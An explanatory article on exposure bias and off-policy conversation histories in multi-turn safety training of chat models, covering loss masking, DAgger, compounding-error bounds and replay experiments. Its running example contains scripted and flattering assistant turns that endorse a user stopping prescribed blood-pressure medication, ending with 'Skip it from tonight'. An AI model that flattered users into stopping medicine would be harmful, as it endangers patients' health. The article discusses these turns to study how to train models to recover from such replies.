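# Off-policy conversation histories and exposure bias in multi-turn safety training

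## Who wrote the earlier assistant turns

An off-policy conversation history contains at least one earlier assistant turn that the chat model reading it didn't write. Developers routinely train chat models on such histories, which come from other models, older versions of the same model, paid writers or scripts. Once people use the model, it mostly continues from its own words. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It matters for safety because some unsafe replies come only late in a conversation, after the user has pushed for a while and the assistant has already made concessions.

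In an example medical conversation, a user whose doctor has prescribed a daily tablet for high blood pressure complains that it makes them tired, adds that they feel fine, and asks whether they still need it. In their second message, they report three weeks of normal readings at home. In the third, they mention a friend who stopped the same tablet and came to no harm. In the fourth, they complain that the doctor is impossible to reach and doesn't listen anyway, and in the fifth they insist that they know their own body and want support, not a lecture. In the sixth, they ask the question they have been working towards, which is whether the assistant agrees that they should stop taking the tablet. A safe reply does not endorse stopping without medical advice, but what else it has to do depends on the assistant's five earlier replies.

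### From a dialogue to a training example

A language model has no separate record of who has spoken. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that every language model continues a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), whether or not it was trained for chat. The chat template is a short piece of code that turns a list of messages into that sequence, wrapping each message in special tokens that mark where it starts and which role it has. A textbook chapter, RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, lists three traditional roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's. When a reply is due, the template adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model writes until it produces an end token.

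Everything the model reads before a reply is the conversation history. For the sixth reply about the tablet, with system prompt $s$, user messages $u$ and assistant messages $a$:

$$h_6 = (s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_5, a_5, u_6), \qquad a_6 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_6)$$

Here the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, treated as a function that maps each history to a probability distribution over replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for dialogue, uses the same setup, with the transcript so far as the state and the next reply as the action.

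The special tokens record each message's role but not its author, so anyone who assembles the message list can put any text under the assistant label. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide to sending requests to its Claude models, states that the programmer normally resends the full history with every request and that the earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude. Even when the model did write the earlier turns, the history may omit some of what it wrote. *One-Pass to Reason* describes the common practice of discarding the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer and passing only the visible response to later turns.

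The training set-up in *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) follows that practice, so that each reply learns from a history without the earlier reasoning.

Training also needs a rule for which tokens the model should learn to produce and which it only reads. This rule is the loss mask. With tokens $t_j$ and a mask $m_j$ that is 1 or 0, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

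*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open instruction datasets, uses this formula with $m_j = 1$ on the assistant's tokens and 0 on the user's. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a standard fine-tuning tool, developers training on whole conversations have to turn on the assistant-only option to get this mask. Without the mask, the model also learns to write the user's turns. The post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* calls training on the unmasked transcript the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research.

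RLHF Book describes two common ways to mask assistant turns. One trains the model only on the final assistant turn, so the tablet conversation yields a single trained reply. The other trains it on every assistant turn, so the same conversation yields six, and the third reply is both a training target and part of the history for the fourth. Masking a turn only removes the pressure to reproduce it. The turn stays in the model's context, so it still affects the probability of everything after it.

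*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models of that name, describes an early case where this mattered. The developers wanted the model to keep following an instruction such as "act as Oscar Wilde" throughout a long dialogue. They attached the instruction to every user message, then removed it from all but the first. The earlier assistant messages no longer matched the altered prompts, so the developers set the loss to zero on all previous turns, including the assistant's.

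### Where the history enters training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the replies in a dataset. The loss above falls as the model assigns more probability to the dataset's reply, given the conversation history in the dataset.

Preference training works from comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert describes an annotator who sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a dialogue dataset, that prompt is usually the whole conversation before the last reply.

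In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual version for chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), draws its prompts from a dataset, as Lambert notes. The model's reply can therefore follow earlier assistant turns that it did not write.

### Off-policy history, off-policy target

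Data are on-policy when they come from the policy in training and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. The difficulty is that people apply these words to different parts of a training example. For Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of training small models with the help of large ones, off-policy training means imitating target outputs from an external source. *UI-Copilot* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, contrasts "off-policy histories" with "self-generated histories", and there the words describe what the model reads. An off-policy history and an off-policy target are separate properties, and a training example can have either without the other:

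| | Another source wrote the sixth reply | The current model wrote the sixth reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Another source wrote turns 1–5** | The model imitates the end of a stored transcript | The model answers a stored transcript, and a judge or reward model scores the answer |
| **The current model wrote turns 1–5** | The model holds the conversation, and a teacher writes the sixth reply for it to imitate | The model holds the whole conversation, and a judge or reward model scores it |

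Training a model on its replies to stored transcripts is only partly on-policy, because the model writes the replies but none of the earlier turns. Gao and colleagues describe this as the common way to apply single-turn methods to dialogue. The history comes from an offline dataset, $x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{off}}$, and the current model generates both candidate replies, $y, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, distinguish two distributions over histories. Training on fixed logs draws from $d_t^{\text{data}}$, which depends on whoever produced the logs, while interactive training draws from $d_t^{\pi}$, which changes with the current policy.

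*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) separates the two properties. The model being trained generates both the intermediate replies, which stay in the history but receive no loss, and the final answer. The guidance comes from outside that model, from a frozen copy of the base model that reads the complete task in a single prompt and supplies target probabilities for each token of the final answer.

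The two properties are not fully independent, because the earlier part of a long reply is context for the later part. When a model learns to imitate the second half of someone else's answer, its context includes the first half, which it did not write either. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves are played in positions a novice will rarely reach.

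According to RLHF Book's *Definitions*, reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy only if exactly the current version of the agent generated it, whereas people who work on preference tuning often also apply the term to data from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model. The strict sense is more useful for safety training because an earlier checkpoint may differ from the current model in the behaviour that training has changed.

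### Sources of assistant turns

The current model is the obvious source, but using it often takes substantial resources. In each conversation, or rollout, the model replies turn after turn, and a person or a user simulator (a second model that plays the user) has to answer it. After enough training, the stored rollouts come from an older policy, and the developer has to generate new ones. A model that already behaves well also produces few failures to learn from. If it wrongly agreed to stopping the tablet in one conversation out of a thousand, a developer who wanted 500 such conversations would need about 500,000 rollouts.

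Using turns from an older checkpoint takes much less work, because its logs already exist and annotators may already have judged them. Human judgements are scarce, which encourages reusing them. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a working assumption among people who collect preference data that the best data are on-policy with respect to earlier checkpoints in training.

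A different model can supply many turns, possibly better ones than the model being trained could write. Lambert describes synthetic data as the dominant way to build fine-tuning sets and considers good responses the easier part, since strong models answer most instructions well. Using conversations that people have already had with another company's assistant costs even less than generating new ones. *How Far Can Camels Go?* uses such conversations, from ShareGPT, to illustrate its loss mask.

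People write assistant turns when a builder wants judgement that no available model has. A pharmacist could write five good replies about the tablet, but would need time and payment for every conversation, so human-written sets tend to be small. RLHF Book reports that around 10,000 human samples were enough for state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT appeared, and that large synthetic sets later did better on most tasks.

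Scripting the earlier assistant turns lets the builder choose which failure appears in them. For example, the builder can have the assistant agree in its first turn and repeat itself four times, and every copy of the conversation will include that failure, even if the model would rarely commit it unprompted. However, the scripted wording may not resemble anything the model would say.

Editing an existing conversation lets a builder change one turn and keep the rest fixed. An edit can also delete turns. *MAIGO* (2026) trains on the model's own conversations but computes its reference probabilities for the middle turns from copies without the earlier assistant replies. An injected turn is a complete assistant message inserted or edited earlier in the history. A prefill is text at the end of the history, in the assistant's role, that the model must continue as if it had begun the reply itself.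 Software handles the two differently. Hugging Face's library removes the end token after a prefill so that the model continues the same message. Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for others, but developers can still write complete earlier assistant turns for those models.

### One question after three histories

Suppose the current model is fairly careful about the tablet. In its first reply, it explains that feeling well on a medicine does not make the medicine unnecessary, and it suggests asking the doctor about the tiredness. When the user brings up the normal readings, it points out that the tablet may be causing them. It warns that the friend's case may be different, then suggests a pharmacist as someone easier to reach. By the fifth reply it has softened a little, telling the user that the decision is theirs but asking them to talk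 to someone first.

An older, more flattering version of the model handles the same five messages differently. It praises the user for listening to their body and mentions the doctor once. It calls the readings excellent and the friend's experience encouraging, and it sympathises about doctors who don't listen. Its fifth reply is "You know yourself better than anyone, and I trust your judgement," and it never tells the user to stop.

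In the script, the assistant immediately agrees that the user can stop if they feel fine. It treats the readings as confirmation and the friend as further evidence, and sees no need to wait for the doctor. Its fifth reply is "I'm with you. Skip it from tonight."

The user's messages are identical in all three versions to isolate the effect of the assistant's turns. This is artificial, since a real user would respond differently to a yes than to a no. After its own careful replies, the model has to keep to a position it has already explained, without drifting further in the direction its fifth reply started. After the flattering replies, it has to disagree for the first time. It has no single false statement to withdraw, but the user could reasonably have taken its repeated encouragement for a yes. After the scripted replies, it has to retract explicit advice, admit that the advice was wrong,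 and find out whether the user has already missed any doses.

The stored reply "No. Keep taking it until you have spoken to your doctor or pharmacist." fits the careful history well. After the flattering history, it is safe but abrupt, and it doesn't correct the earlier encouragement. After the script, it contradicts the assistant's own advice without acknowledging it, and it ignores the possibility that the user has already stopped. The conditional distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_6)$ also differs for each of the three versions of $h_6$. If a dataset contains only the careful history, its loss has no term for the other two, so the model's behaviour after them depends on how it generalises.

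## Exposure bias and how errors compound over turns

A model trained only on careful histories can still produce a careless one through its own replies. If its second reply about the tablet is a little too encouraging, its third reply follows a history unlike any in the training set. If the third reply is worse, the fourth follows a history even less like the training data. Researchers studied this problem before chat models existed, in image-captioning models, where errors compounded from word to word, and in programs that learned to drive by copying a person, where errors compounded from one steering command to the next.

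### One word at a time

Developers usually train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the true text before it. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals et al., 2015) warned that when the model reads its own tokens instead, an early mistake can lead it into contexts it never saw in training, where it quickly makes more mistakes.

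Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, feeds the model some of its own words during training. Before each token, the algorithm randomly chooses whether the model reads the true previous token or one it sampled itself. It usually chooses the true token at first, and does so less often as training goes on. In image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that read only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2, because an untrained model's tokens are nearly random and hard to learn from. Replacing the sampled tokens with random words gave 29.2, so roughly a fifth of the gain would have come from any noise in the prefix.

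Scheduled sampling changes the model's input but not its target. Suppose the stored caption is "a brown dog on grass" and the model samples "dog" as its second word. The third target is still "dog", so the model learns to write "a dog dog". For the same reason, the stored reply about the tablet, which was a good answer in its original conversation, failed after the flattering and scripted histories.

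*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) attributes exposure bias to training in which a model considers only next words that follow the true sequence so far. The paper's method, MIXER, uses reinforcement learning to avoid stale targets, which no longer fit the text the model has generated. The model generates text from its own predictions and is rewarded according to the metric used to evaluate it at test time, such as BLEU.

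### Letting an expert label the learner's mistakes

In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert's actions. It might learn to drive, for example, from recordings of a good driver. Good drivers rarely stray near the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from it. If the program's own steering takes it near the edge, it encounters inputs that were rare in training. This difference between the inputs in training and in use is called covariate shift.

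Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a known result about training that ignores the shift. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits, it can incur up to $T^2\epsilon$ more cost than the expert over $T$ steps, because an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it. The quadratic rate reflects how errors can actually compound, not just a loose proof. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, a 2% error rate on correct prefixes leads to 0.98 expected mistakes over ten steps, against 0.2 if mistakes did not spread.

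Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through the situations that the learner reached and labels each with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

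The expert can also take over some of the actions in early rounds, since a weak learner may reach situations that a better one never would. But Ross and colleagues report that the plainest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. With enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $J$ is the total expected cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy across all the situations that the learners visited. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can put things right within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$. When one wrong action ruins everything that follows, $u$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic rate returns.

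For the tablet conversation, the expert could be a pharmacist who reads the learner's first five replies and writes the sixth. Correcting "Skip it from tonight" in the sixth reply keeps $u$ small only if the user is still there to read the correction.

The guarantee also depends on whether the learner can imitate the expert in these new situations. If it can't, $\epsilon_N$ will be large. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, but a large neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. For chat models, DAgger is better evidence about where to collect labels than about what error rate to expect.

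In a conversation, the "situation" is the whole history. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) makes this point about agents that repair software, where the shift affects both the state of the code and everything the agent has already written, including its reasoning. In that paper's method, the student model works alone until a random turn, when an expert model takes over without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher turn by turn and trains the student on the teacher's labels for the histories they reach. The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent scored 29.8% on software tasks, within five points of stronger agents at the 32-billion scale. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored 27.3%, ahead of representative published systems twice its size. Those systems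 may differ in more than their training histories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the student's own turns.

An expert's labels may also get worse on a learner's histories. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied small models learning to reason from larger ones. They compared a teacher's predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the student's, and the difference grew as the text got longer. They call this reversed exposure bias. They also found that the teacher gave the student's tokens less probability than the student did, but this is weaker evidence, because a teacher that can detect a bad step should give it low probability. Their method has the teacher continue from the last sound step, then places that continuation after the student's error, so that the student trains on a mistake followed by its correction. This improved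 average reasoning scores by about 3%. The same problem applies to safety data if the expert is another chat model, since five flattering replies in the history may affect the expert's sixth reply too.

### A bound for whole conversations

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues carry the compounding argument over to dialogue. A data policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ produced the stored conversations, and training produces a new policy $\pi$. Each conversation has $H$ turns, numbered from 0 to $H-1$. Each turn earns a reward of size at most $R_{\max}$, and $J$ now stands for the expected total reward instead of the cost. As before, $d_t^{\text{data}}$ and $d_t^{\pi}$ are the distributions over histories at turn $t$ when one policy or the other holds the conversation. Two quantities describe how far apart the policies are:

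$$e_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_t^{\text{data}}} \left\| \pi(\cdot \mid h) - \pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid h) \right\|_1, \qquad D_t = \left\| d_t^{\pi} - d_t^{\text{data}} \right\|_1$$

The norm adds up the differences in probability over every outcome. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. The per-turn deviation $e_t$ measures how differently the two policies reply to the same stored histories, and the history mismatch $D_t$ measures how different their histories have become by turn $t$.

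The proof first combines the two. The probability of meeting history $h$ and then giving reply $a$ is $d_t(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the difference between the policies into two parts:

$$d_t^{\pi}(h)\,\pi(a \mid h) - d_t^{\text{data}}(h)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid h) = \left[d_t^{\pi}(h) - d_t^{\text{data}}(h)\right]\pi(a \mid h) + d_t^{\text{data}}(h)\left[\pi(a \mid h) - \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid h)\right]$$

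We take absolute values and sum over all histories and replies. The first part sums to $D_t$, because the probabilities of the replies to each history sum to one, and the second part sums to $e_t$. The two policies' joint distributions over histories and replies therefore differ by at most $D_t + e_t$.

Next, the user answers. The users are the same in both cases, so the same random process turns each history and reply into the next history. Applying one random process to two distributions can't move them further apart, which gives

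$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + e_t$$

Both policies start from the same opening messages, so $D_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality at each turn gives $D_t \le \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} e_i$, which means the history mismatch is at most the sum of the earlier deviations.

At turn $t$, the expected rewards of the two policies can differ by at most $R_{\max}(D_t + e_t)$. Summing over the conversation gives the theorem:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(D_t + e_t) \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,e_i$$

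The factor $H-i$ appears because a deviation at turn $i$ counts once at that turn and at every later turn. A deviation in the first reply has $H$ times the weight of one in the last.

In a ten-turn conversation with rewards between 0 and 1 at each turn, the maximum return is 10. Suppose the two policies deviate by 0.02 at every turn, which means they share 99% of their probability. The weights $10 + 9 + \ldots + 1$ add up to 55, so the bound is $55 \times 0.02 = 1.1$. Of this, 0.2 comes from the deviations themselves and 0.9 from the changed histories. For twenty turns, the bound is 4.2 out of 20, or 21% of the maximum, compared with 11% for ten turns. At 99 turns, the bound equals the maximum return and so rules nothing out.

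The theorem assumes that the users stay the same. Wang and colleagues prove a second theorem of the same form for the gap between simulated and real users.

### Recovery

The inequality $D_{t+1} \le D_t + e_t$ adds every deviation to the mismatch but has no term for recovery. Real conversations can recover from deviations, and how often they do strongly affects the mismatch.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of an unsafe reply at any turn that follows a safe one, and the same chance at the first turn. After an unsafe reply, its next reply is safe with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the chance that reply $t$ is unsafe, then

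$$p_1 = 0.02, \qquad p_{t+1} = (1-r)\,p_t + 0.02\,(1-p_t)$$

Adding up $p_t$ gives the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

| After an unsafe reply, the model | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| never recovers ($r = 0$) | 1.04 | 18.8 |
| recovers half the time ($r = 0.5$) | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| always recovers at once ($r = 1$) | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A conversation five times as long contains about five times as many unsafe replies if the model recovers immediately, but eighteen times as many if it never recovers. Whether errors compound therefore depends on recovery, and even unreliable recovery prevents most of the damage. All three models behave identically as long as the history is clean, so a developer who tested them only on clean histories would measure an unsafe-reply rate of 2% for each. Training on clean histories doesn't distinguish between them either.

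The constant rates are a simplification. A user who keeps pushing probably raises the chance of a first unsafe reply as the conversation goes on, and a model that has agreed four times may be less likely to reverse itself than one that has agreed once. Counting unsafe replies also treats them all as equally harmful. If the user skips the tablet after one bad answer and closes the chat, the model's ability to recover on the next turn makes no difference.

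### What the bound leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in return between the data policy and the new policy. They take this to show that errors in fixed-history training compound quadratically, but the actual gap can be much smaller than the bound. Because the theorem bounds the gap's absolute value, the new policy may even be better. The theorem also doesn't compare training methods, since it holds for any pair of policies, including a data policy and one that learned entirely from its own conversations. It gives a reason to suspect fixed-history training but doesn't show that such training must do worse.

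The bound is also of little use when training is supposed to move the model away from the data policy. Suppose a developer uses stored conversations from the older, flattering assistant in reinforcement learning to make a new model disagree when it should. If training succeeds, the new model's replies barely overlap with the old ones and $e_t$ approaches 2. The bound for ten turns is then close to 110, although the return can't exceed 10. The developer wanted this large deviation, but still needs to know how the new model behaves on histories that it creates itself. $e_t$ doesn't measure this directly because it is averaged over the old model's histories.

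The theorem fits imitation better. There the stored replies come from a source that the model should match, and a small $e_t$ is the aim. Yet even in imitation, the quadratic rate is not inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^\star$ the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

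$$D_{\mathsf H}^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, applied here to distributions over whole trajectories. On the right, $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from. Trajectory length doesn't appear. For deterministic experts, the paper uses this result to derive a performance guarantee that doesn't depend on trajectory length.

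This is consistent with the older result, because the $T^2\epsilon$ bound holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer, while the newer bound starts from a number of complete trajectories, and longer trajectories have more steps to learn from. But the newer bound assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the case where none does, in which errors can amplify again. A learner can still avoid this in principle, but the paper proves a limit on how much any computationally efficient algorithm can reduce this amplification. Even when a matching policy exists, the newer bound is large for a safety dataset of a few thousand conversations, because the dataset is small relative to the range of policies a large network can represent.

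### Do language models correct themselves?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that errors compound much in practice. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real passages, its own writing, real passages with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulate, the model should do clearly worse after its own writing than after a real passage, but they saw no noticeable difference. Even after shuffled passages, the model produced fairly good text.

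He and colleagues found that replacing the model's own prefix with a real one improved the scores of the continuation by about 1% or less, and the improvement didn't grow as the prefix went from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the prefix had a larger effect, lowering scores by between 6% and 10% on one measure. The drop shrank as the model wrote more of its own text after the shuffled part, which they call self-recovery. Human raters who compared continuations of real and model-written prefixes found a gap of around 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text, with no strong upward trend as prefixes got longer.

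He et al. also question whether teacher forcing is a biased objective. Its loss, summed over a whole sequence, is smallest when the model's text has the same distribution as real text, so a model that reached this minimum would have no mismatch between its training and generation contexts. They concede that their measurements are only proxies. A model that ignored its context and drew each word independently would easily pass their test.

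Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reply that this earlier work relied on an informal definition of exposure bias, and they take their own from imitation learning. They show that teacher forcing is equivalent to plain imitation of whatever process produced the training text. The total error over $T$ tokens must then lie between $T\epsilon$, if mistakes don't spread, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case.

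To find out where in this range a real model falls, Arora and colleagues had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings for up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew faster than linearly, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic. It exceeded $T\epsilon$ by 39% with ordinary sampling, 25% with somewhat more random sampling, 61% when the model always took the most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence. The last two methods also produced the most repetitive text.

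The curve is nearly quadratic, but the amounts are modest. An excess of 70% puts the total error at 1.7 times the lower limit, while the upper limit at 512 tokens is 512 times the lower one. Errors did compound in this experiment, but far less than in the worst case. The result is also uncertain because the stand-in expert had to evaluate strange passages that it would seldom generate.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the experiments differed. He and colleagues looked at short continuations after fairly short prefixes, and mostly sampled from the model's full distribution. Arora and colleagues added up errors over several hundred tokens and found the largest excess with the two search methods that don't sample. The size of the effect also varies with the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), which studies models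 that clean up noisy recordings, reports a considerable drop in quality when the model reads its own audio tokens instead of the true ones. These models predict several tokens at once for each moment of sound, which gives them more chances to get one wrong.

Developers often monitor perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text. Arora and colleagues found that, across text lengths, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token, but only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token of generated text. Similarly, a safety-trained model can have a low loss on stored conversations and still behave poorly when it has to continue from its own replies.

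Neither experiment tested dialogue, and recovering from shuffled words is a different task from retracting advice. After a scrambled passage, the model only has to return to normal prose, like nearly all of its training text. The scripted assistant's "I'm with you. Skip it from tonight." is already normal prose. A model could follow it with fluent, relevant sentences and do well on both human ratings that He and colleagues collected. Their consistency rating measured how closely the continuation related to what came before, so a sixth reply that repeated the bad advice would score highly on it.

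## How earlier assistant turns steer the next reply

A model whose history contains "Skip it from tonight" can repeat that advice or withdraw it. If earlier assistant turns had little effect on later ones, who wrote the histories in a training set would matter little. The most direct way to test this effect is to hold the user's messages fixed, change the assistant's turns and compare the replies that follow. Researchers have run this experiment and several similar ones, mostly on coding, arithmetic, search and instruction-following tasks, where a program can check the answer. Their results show how strongly a history can steer a model, but not how often it leads to unsafe advice.

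### A question split over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that several later experiments reuse. It splits questions from existing benchmarks into "shards", which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five, because it leaves out the eight snowballs that melt each hour.

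Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The average score was 90% when the model received the whole question at once and 65% when it received the shards one by one. (Their headline figure of a 39% drop is the average of the relative losses on each task.) When all the shards came in one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a question got somewhat worse, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

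According to Laban and colleagues, models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. The drop from 90% to 65% can't establish this by itself, because a sharded conversation also has different user messages and more of them. A variant of the test in which the user ends a sharded conversation by restating every shard in one message gives better evidence. That message contains everything the model needs, just as the single list does, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6% after it and 90.9% on the list alone. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%. The preceding conversation must have lowered the scores, although its length could account for part of the drop.

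### Replacing the model's own replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the assistant's earlier turns. They ran the sharded test on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The same model wrote a new final reply, and the benchmark's usual checker scored it.

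All five models scored lower when the question came in shards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with an average of 0.186. Across 2,973 replayed conversations, deleting the models' own words raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). That gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from sharding, so either most of the loss has another cause, or deleting the models' words removed useful material along with the harmful.

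The results for separate tasks and models suggest that replacing the replies did remove useful material. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks where the model writes function calls, but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft may be worth building on. Four of the models gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Those counts overstate the edit's effect, because a model's answers vary between runs and some failed conversations would have succeeded if rerun unchanged. The average over all conversations doesn't have this problem, since lucky and unlucky runs should roughly cancel out.

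A one-word reply also makes the history much shorter, which could help a model regardless of what the original reply contained. To check this, Li and colleagues took 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain on this subset was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.039 to 0.035, so the test can't rule out a length effect as large as the 0.027 found in the full set.

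In 237 conversations where sharding had clearly hurt the result, Li and colleagues also replaced one assistant reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and let the model rewrite all its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the final score. Replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions they tried, helped at 31.5% and hurt at 10.8%. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no relation to how far the reply was from the end of the conversation.

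The 63.7% figure is on the high side because each conversation had about six chances to improve. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, 17 did not give the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution when building safety data by altering one turn of a stored conversation. Many single edits may not make the last reply better or worse, and a turn's position is a poor predictor of whether it matters.

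All these replays keep the user's messages the same, even where a user would have reacted differently to a different reply. Giving the three tablet histories identical complaints makes the same simplification. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations instead of sharded questions. They compared replies that four models wrote after the full history with replies written after a reduced one, and had GPT-5 judge which was better. Quality fell modestly when they replaced the earlier assistant turns with a placeholder. When they replaced each of those turns with a one-sentence summary, the models often did as well as or better than with the full text.

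In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when its earlier code was in the history, but it wrote the t-SNE version correctly when that code was removed. The researchers call this harm from an earlier reply "context pollution". They also found that 36.4% of the later user messages in their sample could stand on their own, which helps explain why models could often do without the rest of the conversation.

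Despite the paper's title, the assistant turns in its main experiment came from the logs, so the models were mostly given another assistant's replies. In a supplementary experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier replies instead, and removing them often left quality about the same. If anything, the models benefited more from the other assistant's replies than from their own, though the comparison is indirect.

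### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Replacing earlier replies with a neutral word shows that they had an effect, but not which of their properties caused it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, varied one property, the share of earlier answers that were wrong. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen error rate, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

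When the history contained no errors, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, because a model that errs creates a history in which it is more likely to err again. The usual assumption of a fixed chance of error per turn therefore underestimates how often long conversations go wrong. The name fits the experiment only loosely, because the wrong answers were written by a program that imitated the model's format, which made the histories off-policy.

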